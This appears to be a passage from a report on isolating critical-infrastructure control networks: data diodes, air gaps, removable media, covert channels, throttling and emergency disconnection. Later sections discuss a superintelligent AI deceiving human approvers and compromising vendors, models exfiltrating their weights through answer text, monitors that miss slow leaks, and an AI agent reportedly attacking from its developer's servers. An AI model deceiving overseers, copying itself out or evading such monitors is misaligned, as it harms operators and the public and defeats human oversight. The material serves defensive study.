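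Some products imitate a diode in software. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* proposes a "diode-like" policy that lets readings travel from an electricity substation to a cloud service and blocks anything that users of the cloud dashboard try to send back. The paper does not claim that this is as secure as a hardware diode. The proposed link uses TLS encryption, which normally runs over TCP, so acknowledgements have to travel back into the substation. An attacker who defeated the software could use that return path.

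A real diode also blocks inbound messages that the operator wants. A vendor cannot reprogram a pump controller through it, and a power company cannot receive dispatch orders. A second diode pointing inward would let the orders in, along with anything an attacker had hidden in them. Where data has to enter, the directorate suggests considering a cross-domain solution, a gateway designed to control what passes between networks with different levels of trust.

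### Air gaps and diodes at US nuclear plants

According to Story and den Besten, nuclear power plants are the main users of data diodes apart from governments handling secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets rules for US plants, licenses them and inspects them. Its *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* describes the digital equipment that performs safety and security functions as isolated from outside networks, including the internet. Each operator must have a cybersecurity plan that the commission has approved. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, writes in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that the plants use either air gaps or hardware devices to separate control systems from front-office computers.

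The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the public draft of guidance that the commission finalised in February 2023, gives an example of an acceptable design in which the plant's systems are arranged in five nested levels. Level 4, the innermost, holds the safety and security systems and the equipment that supports them. Data may flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and the commission prefers that hardware enforce the direction. An operator must justify any exception that lets a machine at a lower level initiate communication with a protected one, and must analyse the risk.

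An operator can also remove digital connections altogether, and the draft mentions analogue signals as one way to do this. A varying electrical current can carry a pipe's temperature reading to an instrument, but it cannot deliver a program.

The commission does not consider a diode sufficient by itself. An attacker could bypass it through the supply chain, portable storage, a wireless signal or a person inside the plant, so the operator also needs ways to detect tampering and recover from it. When updating software behind a diode, staff have to check the updates for known malware and make sure nobody alters them on the way in.

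The guidance is voluntary, and operators may meet the underlying rules in other ways. They have objected mainly to how much equipment the rules cover. In 2010 the commission decided that the rules extend to equipment outside the reactor systems if it has a link to radiological safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute complains that operators have had to identify thousands of digital assets at each reactor, most of them irrelevant to radiological safety, and that protecting them all takes effort away from the important ones. In 2014 it asked the commission to narrow the rule, but NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021) rejected the request. The institute represents companies that would save money under a narrower rule, but its argument resembles the first step of *CI Fortify*, which also calls for a minimum list, and it is difficult to agree on what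 belongs on one.

US nuclear security rules may become looser. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes moving from prescriptive rules to performance goals for physical security, and also changing the cybersecurity requirements, to give operators more freedom in how they comply.

Nuclear plants show that strict separation can work for years in a large commercial business, but they have advantages that other operators lack. A reactor sits on one guarded site, and its owner has security staff and an inspector who checks their work. The plant can also shut down safely and wait if the grid outside is disturbed, while a water utility has to keep supplying water.

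### Hidden dependencies that break isolation

Even at a single site, the services that a control network borrows from the office can defeat a clean disconnection. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the usual ones, and each can cause a different kind of failure:

- **Login.** A central directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, checks passwords for both networks. Once it is out of reach, operators who are not already logged in may be unable to use their own control screens.
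- **Names and addresses.** Computers find each other through a service that translates names into network addresses, and many get their own address on a temporary basis from another. Machines can drop off the network when that temporary address expires.
- **Certificates.** These digital documents prove a machine's identity. If the server that renews them is in the office, devices may start rejecting each other when the old ones run out.
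- **Time.** Controllers and servers often take the time from the office or the internet. Without it their clocks drift apart, which scrambles the record of events and can cause some login systems to refuse valid users.
- **Storage.** A SCADA server that keeps its files on a shared storage network may lose its own data when staff disconnect it.
- **Virtual machines.** One physical computer can run several simulated ones. If the SCADA server and the billing system share a computer in this way, nobody can unplug one and leave the other, and an attacker who takes over the underlying computer controls both.
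- **Backups and documents.** Copies of controller settings and firmware may sit in the office filing system. Their absence goes unnoticed until a controller fails and an engineer needs to rebuild it.

The same goes for switches and routers that the two networks share, especially in data centres, and for backup power, cooling and door locks that staff manage over the office network.

Some of these failures appear within seconds, but others appear only after days, when an address or a certificate expires. An operator who disconnects for an hour without problems therefore learns little about what might fail in the second week. The directorate also advises against testing one vital system at a time, because that may not reveal how the systems depend on each other.

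The remedy is to build local versions of these services inside the control network, so that it has its own login directory, clock, storage and backups. Physical separation depends on this work, so a utility cannot buy an air gap as a single product. The operator also has to maintain a second set of servers and find a way to get updates to them across the gap.

### Sites spread over a region

Isolation is harder for a water system with a well on one side of town and a tank on the other, because the pump at the well has to respond to the water level in the tank. Cutting every link would protect each site from outsiders, but the pump would lose the reading that controls it. Someone would have to drive to the tank to check the level, or the pump would have to run on a timer or a local pressure switch.

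Such an operator can still try to isolate its whole network from everyone else's. A power company with its own fibre along its transmission lines has a reasonable chance, since it can reserve fibres or wavelengths for the control network from end to end. Most small utilities have no comparable network and rely on a telephone or mobile company. Their control traffic then passes through that company's equipment, which they cannot inspect or do without.

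The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that operators who depend on a carrier use strong encryption over the line and plan how to keep critical services connected if the carrier fails. It advises operators whose vital systems must face the internet to strengthen the boundary and be ready to rebuild those systems quickly after an attack.

For a small utility that needs remote access, the first improvement is more modest. CISA recommends moving the equipment from the public internet to a private network connection and requiring a VPN with a strong password and a phishing-resistant second form of identification. A utility that uses mobile modems would still lose contact with its pumps whenever the mobile network went down.

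## What still crosses an air gap: removable media, people and stray signals

A plant with no outside connection still needs software updates, new settings and spare parts, and its engineers still need copies of its records. Staff have to carry all of these across the gap by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate lists infected removable media among the risks of isolation, because operators who disconnect their systems come to depend on portable drives.

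### How an update enters a disconnected plant

Suppose a town has disconnected its control network, and the maker of its pump controllers releases new firmware, the software built into the device. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide from the US standards agency, sets out controls for this situation. A utility that followed them, and added a second person to check the work, would do roughly the following:

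1. A manager approves the transfer and names the person, the file and its purpose. NIST recommends prohibiting portable media without this approval.
2. An engineer downloads the file on an office computer and calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The engineer compares it with the hash that the maker supplies, preferably by phone or on paper, since an intruder who swapped the file on the maker's website could also swap the hash beside it.
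3. The engineer copies the file to a drive that the utility bought itself and keeps locked away, with a label showing who may use it and on which network. NIST regards a drive from anyone else as untrusted.
4. The engineer plugs the drive into a scanning station, a computer that checks media for malware and does no other work.
5. The engineer puts the drive in a locked container or encrypts its contents, sets it to read-only and takes it to the plant.
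6. A second employee recalculates the hash and watches the installation. The plant's computer has one usable port, because staff have disabled the others or filled them with epoxy. It starts nothing from the drive automatically, runs only approved programs and alerts staff whenever someone inserts a drive.
7. The computer logs the user, the drive's serial number and the time. The engineer scans the drive again and reformats it before anyone uses it elsewhere.

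Records leave by a similar route. If a pump keeps tripping, for example, an engineer may copy its log to a drive for the vendor to study. Scanning the drive on the way out protects the office. It can also reveal that the control network already has malware on it, if the drive was clean when it went in and infected when it came out. Routine readings can leave through a data diode instead, so nobody has to carry them.

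The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the stations used to scan removable media, a process engineers call "sheep dipping", may not receive updates while a plant is isolated. A scanner that is three months out of date can miss malware that appeared in that time. Keeping one station on the office side, where it can update itself, and a second inside the plant would help, but neither is likely to recognise malware written for a single target.

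Write-once discs, digital signatures and the second employee add protection that NIST's guide doesn't cover. Once an engineer has finalised a write-once disc, no computer can add to it, so it can't pick up malware in the plant or carry stolen data out. A digital signature is stronger than a bare hash because an intruder who alters the file can't produce a valid new signature without the maker's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. With the second employee involved, an attacker has to fool or bribe two people. A utility with a single operator could ask a colleague in the next town to confirm the hash by phone.

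All this takes time, and the plant's software will fall behind on updates. Unpatched flaws matter less when no one can reach the machines from the internet, except for those that let a removable drive infect a computer. These are just as dangerous behind an air gap, so they are the ones to patch first.

### Agent.btz and Stuxnet

In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, disclosed that an infected flash drive had caused a serious breach of military networks in 2008. Someone had plugged it into a laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware, which researchers call Agent.btz, spread through both unclassified and classified systems. It crossed between them because people moved drives from one to the other. Windows computers of the time could also run a program from a drive automatically through a feature called Autorun, which NIST now tells operators to disable. The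 Pentagon banned removable drives for more than a year.

Stuxnet was discovered in 2010 after reaching the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, a research review, lists infected USB drives as one suspected route. Disabling Autorun would not have been enough to stop the malware, because it exploited a Windows flaw that let it run without any action by the user. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) notes that it also carried signed code, which made it look trustworthy. A signature check can't show whether a file was signed with a stolen key.

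The gap at Natanz still made the attackers' work harder. An intruder on a connected network can look around, try something and adjust. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* notes that attackers without a connection get no immediate feedback and can carry out only what they planned beforehand. It expects such attacks to be local, with medium impact. "Medium" seems too mild for Stuxnet, which physically damaged centrifuges. But its makers did have to study the plant in advance and revise the software several times.

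AI might weaken this protection. A model small enough to run on a plant's own computers could explore the network and make decisions there without outside instructions. Frontier models need far more computing power than a control workstation has, though some smaller open-weight models run on ordinary PCs. This is speculative, but it is a reason to limit which programs the plant's computers may run.

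ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared the 17 publicly known sets of malware designed to cross air gaps. All of them used USB drives and carried out espionage, and only one or so also attempted sabotage. More than three-quarters relied on Autorun or malicious shortcut files, and all ran on Windows. About half could only send data out, so their operators could not give them new commands. Several had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

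Such attacks have continued since ESET's count. A group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal data from European governments' isolated systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

### How often infected drives turn up in industry

Security companies' figures give very different impressions of the danger. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the Russian company's software blocked threats from removable media on 0.24 percent of industrial computers that quarter, compared with 2.84 percent for email and 7.61 percent for the internet. The figure for removable media was 0.33 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q4 2025* (2026), and has fallen every quarter since.

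In these figures, the internet is about 30 times as common a source as drives, which supports disconnecting. But they are probably a poor guide to plants that have already disconnected. ESET points out that computers on isolated networks don't send reports back to security companies, and staff at these plants presumably use drives more than other people do.

Honeywell, which sells USB scanners to industrial sites, found that one in four of the incidents its response team handled involved someone plugging in a USB device, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware and USB attacks are hammering OT systems*. Customers call that team when something has gone wrong, so the share doesn't measure how often an ordinary drive is infected. Honeywell's scanner data are a better guide to that. SecurityWeek reports that the scanners checked over 31 million files between October 2024 and March 2025 and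 blocked nearly 5,000, or about one in 6,200. A plant that brought in 1,000 files a month would block about one every six months, if its files were typical.

Much of what the scanners caught was old and untargeted. The most common finds included Ramnit, a worm that criminals first used for banking fraud. Malware like this reaches a plant because an employee has used the same drive at home, and a scanner with a reasonably recent update will stop it. The scanners also found 124 previously unseen threats, and a scanner that only compares files with a list of known malware would have missed them.

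### Sound, heat, light and radio

Researchers have found many ways for an infected computer to send data without a network or a drive. It can flicker a light, vary the noise of its fans or make its circuits give off radio waves, and a nearby device can decode the signal. All of these methods require malware to be on the computer already. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), a review of these methods, assumes that the malware arrived through a supplier or a deceived employee, and that nothing interferes with the signal.

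The speeds vary greatly. The table draws on the survey and three experimental papers: *LED-it-GO* (2017) on hard drive activity lights, *DiskFiltration* (2016) on drive noise, and *Talking to the Airgap* on signals sent into a device. The fastest rate and the greatest distance were not always achieved together. The fourth column is calculated from the fastest rate.

| Signal | Fastest rate | Greatest distance | Time to send one megabyte | What it needs | Source |
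|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, in or out | 8 bits per hour | 0.4 m | 114 years | Two computers side by side | *LED-it-GO* |
| Radio from memory circuits, out | 2 bits per second | 1.5 m | 46 days | An infected phone | Park and colleagues |
| Sound, in or out | 20 bits per second | 19.7 m | 4.6 days | Speakers and microphones | *DiskFiltration* |
| Radio from a graphics card, out | 400 bits per second | 7 m | 5.6 hours | A phone with an FM receiver | Park and colleagues |
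| Hard-drive light, out | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 33 minutes | An optical sensor | *LED-it-GO* |
| Laser, in | 18,200 bits per second | 25 m | 7 minutes | A clear view of an indicator light | Staat and colleagues |
| Radio, in | 100,000 bits per second | 20 m | 80 seconds | A transmitter nearby | Staat and colleagues |

Even a slow channel can leak a password or an encryption key. Sending a 256-bit key by sound takes 13 seconds. This is a greater concern for an embassy than for a water utility, which has few such secrets.

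Signals going in therefore matter more for a plant. Staat and colleagues showed that a small computer with no radio can act as a receiver, because the metal tracks on its circuit board pick up radio waves. All 14 devices they tested did so, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone. At 20 metres they achieved 1,000 bits per second, enough to send a 100-character command in less than a second, and the signal can pass through walls. An attacker could use it to send new orders to malware already inside the plant, which the makers of Stuxnet had no way to do.

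Such an attacker would need malicious code on the right controller, detailed knowledge of its hardware and a transmitter within about 20 metres. Anyone who can get that close to a rural pumping station could more easily cut through the fence and break in. The method makes more sense against a guarded site, whose operator can also more easily afford shielding.

Some channels work only if someone breaks an ordinary security rule. *SPECTER* (2026) describes malware that signals by switching the power to a USB port on and off, which a phone charging from that port can detect. A plant that bans plugging phones into its control computers closes that route, although someone who can see the lights on an attached device could still read the signal. ESET found no confirmed attack that used a covert physical signal and recommends defending against infected drives first, which is good advice for a utility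 with little money.

### Forgotten modems and vendors' laptops

A mobile modem that a contractor left in a cabinet years ago is a much greater danger than data leaking through a flickering light. An attacker can use the modem from any country without malware inside the plant, and it can carry a megabyte in about a second. The Minnesota attackers got in through mobile modems whose owners knew about them. If the owner has forgotten a modem, nobody will change its password or unplug it in an emergency, and the plant has no air gap even if its network diagram shows one.

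The connection map that the Australian Signals Directorate asks for will include only the links someone remembers. To find the rest, a utility can check its phone bills for lines nobody recognises and look inside its cabinets for aerials.

A vendor's laptop is harder to exclude because it is needed for legitimate work. The technician may have connected it to another customer's network the day before, and now plugs it straight into a controller without taking it through the scanning station. The laptop also carries software that can reprogram the controller. A utility can avoid this by having the technician use the utility's own engineering laptop, kept on site, so that only the files have to come in from outside.

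South Korea's experience suggests that separating internal networks from the internet helps but leaves risks from people and suppliers. Its government agencies began doing this in 2008, and Park and colleagues cite reports from government and financial authorities that security incidents fell significantly afterwards. However, the authorities were judging their own policy, and hackers still breached a hydropower research institute in 2014 and the defence ministry in 2016.

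### Would a gap hold against a superintelligence?

All of these intruders were people, or malware that people had written. Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied shutting down the internet, and a colleague, Heitzenrater, consider a far more capable attacker in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025). They hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible, because a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They don't claim that a perfect defence is possible, but they expect layers of safeguards to use up the attacker's time and energy and make it more likely that someone notices.

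In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, the pair move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio and adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

The one-time pad is secure however intelligent the attacker is. Alice encrypts a message *M* by combining each of its bits with a bit of the random key *K*. For any intercepted text *C*, every possible message of that length corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. So P(*M* | *C*) = P(*M*), and an attacker who sees *C* learns nothing about the message except its length.

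This result is less useful to a plant than to a spy, because a plant mainly needs to know that a command, such as one to open a valve, is genuine. A one-time pad hides a message but doesn't stop anyone from altering it, since changing a bit of the encrypted text changes the same bit of the message. One-time authentication codes offer a similar mathematical guarantee against forgery, and a 32-bit code can limit a forger's chance of success to about one in four billion. But staff would have to carry fresh keys to both ends by hand, so the guarantee would depend on the same people and drives as a firmware update.

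Vermeer and Heitzenrater also argue that an AI's attempts to persuade people to help it may fail and risk detection, and that requiring several people to approve an action makes persuasion harder. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of deceiving any one person, it has a 0.1 percent chance of deceiving three, provided they judge independently. Over a thousand unnoticed tries, it would still have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If someone reports half the failed attempts, and the first report ends the attack, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent however often it tries. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the protection from requiring several approvals depends heavily on people recognising and reporting failed deceptions.

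Critics reply that human attackers have already beaten these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and a thief who tricks someone into handing over a key doesn't need to break the encryption. Radio shielding doesn't stop an employee from carrying data out. Critics also cite informal experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence in typed conversations, and some of the volunteers guarding him agreed to let him out. He never published the conversations, and each volunteer decided alone, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a group of trained staff would respond.

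The objection shows that air gaps fail as people run them, not that every layered defence must fail. Vermeer and Heitzenrater could answer that Natanz lacked several of the layers they propose. But their hypothesis remains untested, and the only evidence comes from human attackers. An AI that is better than people at deception should do at least as well as those attackers.

The supply chain is the hardest part to defend. Suppose a superintelligence has taken over the company that makes a utility's controllers, and the company releases an update with a hidden fault. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the scanner finds no known malware. Both employees approve the file because it is the one the company sent. More approvers would not help, since they would all see the same evidence. The utility can reduce the danger by installing fewer updates and trying each one on a single controller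 first, though an attacker could set the fault to appear months later.

An air gap would still prevent attacks on thousands of plants at once over the internet, and even a superintelligence would have to work through people and deliveries. Physical limits are most dependable when engineers build them into the machinery. A chemical pump that draws from a small tank holding a single safe dose cannot poison the water, whatever commands its controller sends.

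## Limiting connections and bandwidth

A tank that holds a single safe dose limits the harm a command can do, but doesn't block the command. Operators can apply the same idea to a network connection they need to keep. A power company that needs dispatch orders, or a town whose vendor looks after its pumps from another city, can limit how much passes through the connection in a given time.

The word "throttling" covers three measures, which work against different attacks:

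- A volume cap limits how much data a connection can carry per second or per day.
- A connection cap limits how many new machines a computer can contact, or how many login attempts it accepts, in a given time.
- A physical rate limit restricts how fast a valve, pump or generator can change what it is doing, whoever sends the command.

### What a volume cap delays

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 1 megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 1 kilobit per second, a thousand times slower, a 100-byte command to open a valve still arrives in 0.8 seconds.

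The table gives more examples. Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), disrupted the internet in January 2003. Its code was only 376 bytes long, according to *Slamdunk* (Ször and Perriot, 2003). The other sizes in the table are illustrative.

| What is sent | Size | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control command | 100 bytes | 0.8 seconds | under 1 millisecond |
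| Slammer worm | 376 bytes | 3 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| Controller firmware | 5 megabytes | 11 hours | 40 seconds |
| Small AI model | 20 gigabytes | 5 years | 44 hours |
| Large AI model | 1 terabyte | 254 years | 93 days |

A volume cap hinders the theft of large files and the copying of large AI models, but not sabotage carried out by sending commands. It would hardly have affected the attacks on Aliquippa and Muleshoe. It would also barely hinder an AI agent directing an attack from outside, because the agent mostly exchanges text, and a screen of 2,000 characters takes 16 seconds to send even at 1 kilobit per second. But the cap would make it much harder for the agent to copy into the plant a model that could continue the attack after staff cut the connection.

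A cap can also slow down preparations for sabotage. If a utility sends out 100 readings of 20 bytes each every five seconds, it uses 3.2 kilobits per second, so a cap of 10 kilobits per second would leave plenty of room. Under that cap, an intruder would need about 93 days to copy 10 gigabytes of drawings and controller settings, the kind of material Stuxnet's makers needed. Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed in American networks for years, so the delay is useful only if someone looks at the traffic in the meantime.

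### The virus throttle

Connection caps began as a defence against worms. In his 2002 paper *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson, of Hewlett-Packard's British laboratory, pointed out that an infected computer tries to reach as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, often to machines it has contacted recently. His throttle limits outgoing connections, which keeps an infected computer from passing the worm on but doesn't prevent infection.

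Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The software keeps a list of up to five machines that the computer has recently contacted.
2. A request to connect to a machine on the list goes through immediately.
3. When the list is full, a request to any other machine joins a queue.
4. Once a second, the software releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same machine. That machine replaces the oldest one on the list.
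5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the software blocks all new connections.

A worm that tries *r* new machines per second adds *r* requests to the queue each second, while the throttle releases one. The queue should therefore fill after about 100 / (*r* − 1) seconds. The laboratory's measurements, which Williamson, Twycross and colleagues report in *Virus Throttling* (2003), come close to this:

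| New machines tried per second | Calculated time to stop | Measured time to stop | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 seconds | 106 seconds | 104 |
| 5 | 25 seconds | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| 20 | 5.3 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 second | 0.9 seconds | 1 |

The throttle stopped Nimda, a fast worm of the time, in a quarter of a second. Ordinary users barely noticed it. When three people used it for two months, about 98 percent of their 82,000 connections went through without delay, and the longest delay was five seconds.

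The throttle doesn't stop a worm that tries only one new machine per second, because the queue never fills, but the worm spreads much more slowly at that rate. Slammer picked at random from about 4.3 billion internet addresses. If 120,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, the figure that *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics* uses, about one try in 36,000 would succeed. In the standard epidemic model, the worm would infect half of those machines in about eight minutes at 850 tries per second, and in about five days at one try per second. Antivirus companies needed hours to days to respond to a new worm, so five days would often have been enough.

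A connection throttle doesn't help much against an intruder who already knows which network to attack. At the permitted rate, an AI agent could contact every machine on AISI's simulated office network in about 20 seconds, so an agent that spends hours working through them would never trigger the throttle.

The other weakness was that the throttle did little unless most computers had it. On a test network of 16 computers, Nimda infected every machine in about 20 minutes when none had the throttle, and couldn't spread when all of them did. With throttles on half the computers, it spread about as fast as with none. It slowed clearly only when 12 of the 16 were protected, and even then it reached about half the machines in the first 20 minutes. Malware can also switch off a throttle on a computer it has infected. Jamil and Chen therefore favour putting throttles in routers, each of which can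 cover many computers. In their simulations, limiting traffic in both directions worked much better than limiting outgoing traffic alone, although a router needs time to recognise an incoming worm.

Hewlett-Packard began selling Virus Throttle for its servers in February 2005 (Fisher, 2005, *HPs Virus Throttle Aims to Halt Worms Spread*). Microsoft put a related limit into Windows XP. *Nätverksproblem med Windows XP SP2*, a Swedish page that reproduces Microsoft's explanation, says that Windows XP limits the number of connection attempts awaiting an answer and queues the rest. Microsoft's *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista* gives the limit as ten and notes that it is off by default from Vista's second service pack.

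Connection caps remain common in firewalls, mail servers and websites, where they mostly guard against floods of traffic and password guessing. For a utility, a cap on login attempts is probably the most useful kind. A script making one guess per second could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under three hours. At five guesses an hour, it would need 83 days. The cap doesn't help if the code is still a default like 1111, which an attacker would try first. A cap also lets an attacker lock out the staff by guessing wrong on purpose, so operators need a way to log in at the machine itself.

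Inside a control network, operators can improve on the original throttle by listing the machines each device may connect to and blocking everything else. A PLC normally communicates with the same few machines for years, so its list can be short. A SCADA server needs a longer one because it may poll 60 controllers in turn, which a throttle that keeps only five addresses on its list would treat as worm traffic.

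### Outgoing-traffic caps at AI developers

Volume caps are more useful to frontier AI developers than to water utilities, because the developers worry most about bulk theft. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fill a very large file, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic that seems unusually heavy. The company expects the limits to become low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed.

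Edher, who works on infrastructure security at Anthropic, explained the reasoning in a 2026 conference talk, *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*. According to a published summary, a true air gap is impractical because researchers work remotely, but their legitimate traffic runs at megabytes per second while the model weights take up terabytes. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take nearly 12 days, and a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no bandwidth for the researchers.

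A bandwidth cap can't go below what customers need, and an intruder can hide stolen data in the wording of a model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose that a trusted second server rerun the same requests with the same random numbers and check that the words match. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

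Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, object that thieves could compress the weights 16 to 100 times before taking them, then repair the damage with further training. The paper models a thief who uses 200,000 customer accounts to steal a model of 1.8 trillion parameters. On its assumptions, if each account receives ten pages of text and one image a day, the theft takes 118 days at full size and less than four days with the weights compressed 32 times. With text alone, the same compression shortens the theft from 16 years to about six months. If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the text-only theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from about one in 400 to 83 percent.

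Those results depend on compression that nobody has shown to work on a frontier model. The 16-fold figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a general knowledge test fell by 1.6 points. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent under milder compression, although the team spent far less computing on the repairs. Brown and colleagues still recommend upload limits as a simple and effective defence.

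A patient thief could also leak the data slowly enough to escape notice. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught the cruder leaks after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, but failed to catch some slow ones within 250 answers. The fastest leak it missed entirely carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service producing a million tokens per second would need more than eight years to leak a terabyte. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, roughly a dozen pages, so the monitor protects model weights far better than short secrets such as keys and passwords.

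These caps help protect infrastructure indirectly, by making it harder for a criminal to steal a powerful model or for a model to copy itself elsewhere. They make no difference to open-weight models, which anyone can download. They do little against an agent that attacks from its developer's servers, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026, because sending commands uses little bandwidth.

### Throttling data centres and public networks

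Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a bandwidth cap inside the data centre. The cap is meant to let a company show a foreign government or a regulator that its chips are serving customers and not training a new model. Large-scale training requires groups of chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. On a cluster of four chips, training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, and none of the text, image or video services exceeded 1 megabyte per second.

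For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each training step would normally involve exchanging about 1.3 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second that takes more than 15 days, whereas a typical step takes around ten seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to get around the limit with a training method in which machines exchange data only once every 500 steps. With that method, the exchange would still average about 45 minutes per step. Better methods could reduce the traffic further, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that their prototype is unrealistic in several ways. Loading a model onto the chips would also exceed the limit, even if the company only wants to use it to answer questions. The cap might be useful in a treaty, but it would not slow an attack by a model that already exists.

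Internet providers could in principle cap connections on the public network to stop AI agents from searching it for vulnerable machines. A cap would work best against a worm, including one written by an AI, because a worm needs to reach huge numbers of machines quickly. It would do much less against an agent with a list of targets. Under a cap of one new address per second, a single computer could try an address for each of America's 152,000 public water systems in 42 hours, and a hundred computers could do it in 25 minutes.

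Connection limits would also disrupt ordinary services. Williamson, Twycross and colleagues found that web crawlers, network scanners and the servers that look up internet names all behave like infected machines, so a provider would have to exempt them. An AI agent doing research for a paying customer may also visit many sites, and its encrypted traffic can look the same to a provider as an attacker's. A law could instead require developers to slow the models themselves.

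### Limits built into the machinery

Physical rate limits work whether the command comes from an operator, a thief or an AI. Suppose water flows at 1.5 metres per second through a 3-kilometre main with a valve at the end. If the valve shuts almost instantly, the moving water slams against it and sends a pressure wave back along the pipe. Engineers estimate the surge by multiplying the water's density, the speed of the wave and the change in the water's speed. With a wave travelling at 1,200 metres per second, that gives

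1,000 × 1,200 × 1.5 = 1.8 million pascals,

or about 18 times atmospheric pressure, which is enough to burst many pipes.

If the gearing makes the valve take 60 seconds to close, a common approximation is twice the density times the pipe's length times the water's speed, divided by the closing time:

2 × 1,000 × 3,000 × 1.5 / 60 = 150,000 pascals.

This is about a twelfth of the earlier surge. An attacker can still close the valve, but can't use it to burst the main.

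A limit on how fast a setting may change, called a ramp rate, also gives staff time to notice a harmful change. If a dosing pump can raise the chlorine level by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre each hour, going from 1 milligram per litre to the US limit of 4 takes at least 30 hours. A daily test by hand would catch the rise even if an intruder had falsified the readings on the operators' screens.

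A limit built into the equipment is harder to remove remotely than one set in software. Many ramp rates are numbers in a PLC's program, and anyone who can reprogram the PLC can change them. The Iranian-linked hackers of 2026 had that kind of access, since they tampered with project files. An attacker can't use a network to change gearing, a narrow pipe or a small pump motor. The same is true of a simple pressure relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure exceeds a set level. Vermeer and Heitzenrater have limits like these in mind when they argue that even a superintelligence would be subject to physics.

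An independent safety trip has its own sensor and shuts the equipment down when a reading goes too high, whatever the main controller is doing. But many modern trips are computers themselves. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers with malware known as Triton. The plant shut down, apparently because of an error in the attackers' code rather than because anyone had detected them. A float switch or a mechanical overspeed trip is cruder but has no software to hack.

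All of these devices protect equipment and people better than they protect the service. An attacker can turn off every pump without exceeding a ramp-rate limit, or push a process just far enough to trigger an automatic shutdown, and the town still loses its water. Ramp-rate limits would not have prevented the Ukrainian blackouts either, because a circuit breaker has to open quickly to do its job. Limits can also hinder staff, for instance when firefighters suddenly need more pressure. An operator can allow for this with an override that works only with a key at the machine, so nobody can lift the limit remotely.

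## Disconnecting in an emergency

Caps and slow valves protect a plant all the time, but a harmful command can still arrive over any connection the plant needs for its daily work. An operator can normally keep such a connection open and cut it when an attack looks likely. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a graduated isolation plan, a sequence of disconnections that ends in full isolation, with a trigger for each step. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the agency, calls full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience".

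### Five steps to full isolation

The directorate's example is a fictitious electricity transmission company. It takes these steps in order as the threat grows:

1. The company ends remote workers' access to OT. An engineer at home normally logs in to an intermediate computer, called a jump host, and goes on from there to the control network. Without this route, a thief with the engineer's password can't use it from abroad, but the engineer has to drive to work.
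2. It ends remote access from its own premises. Staff can no longer log in to control equipment from their office desks, and neither can an intruder who has taken over an office computer.
3. It cuts every connection between OT and its other systems. Readings stop flowing to the office, and the control network has to rely on its own login directory, clock and backups.
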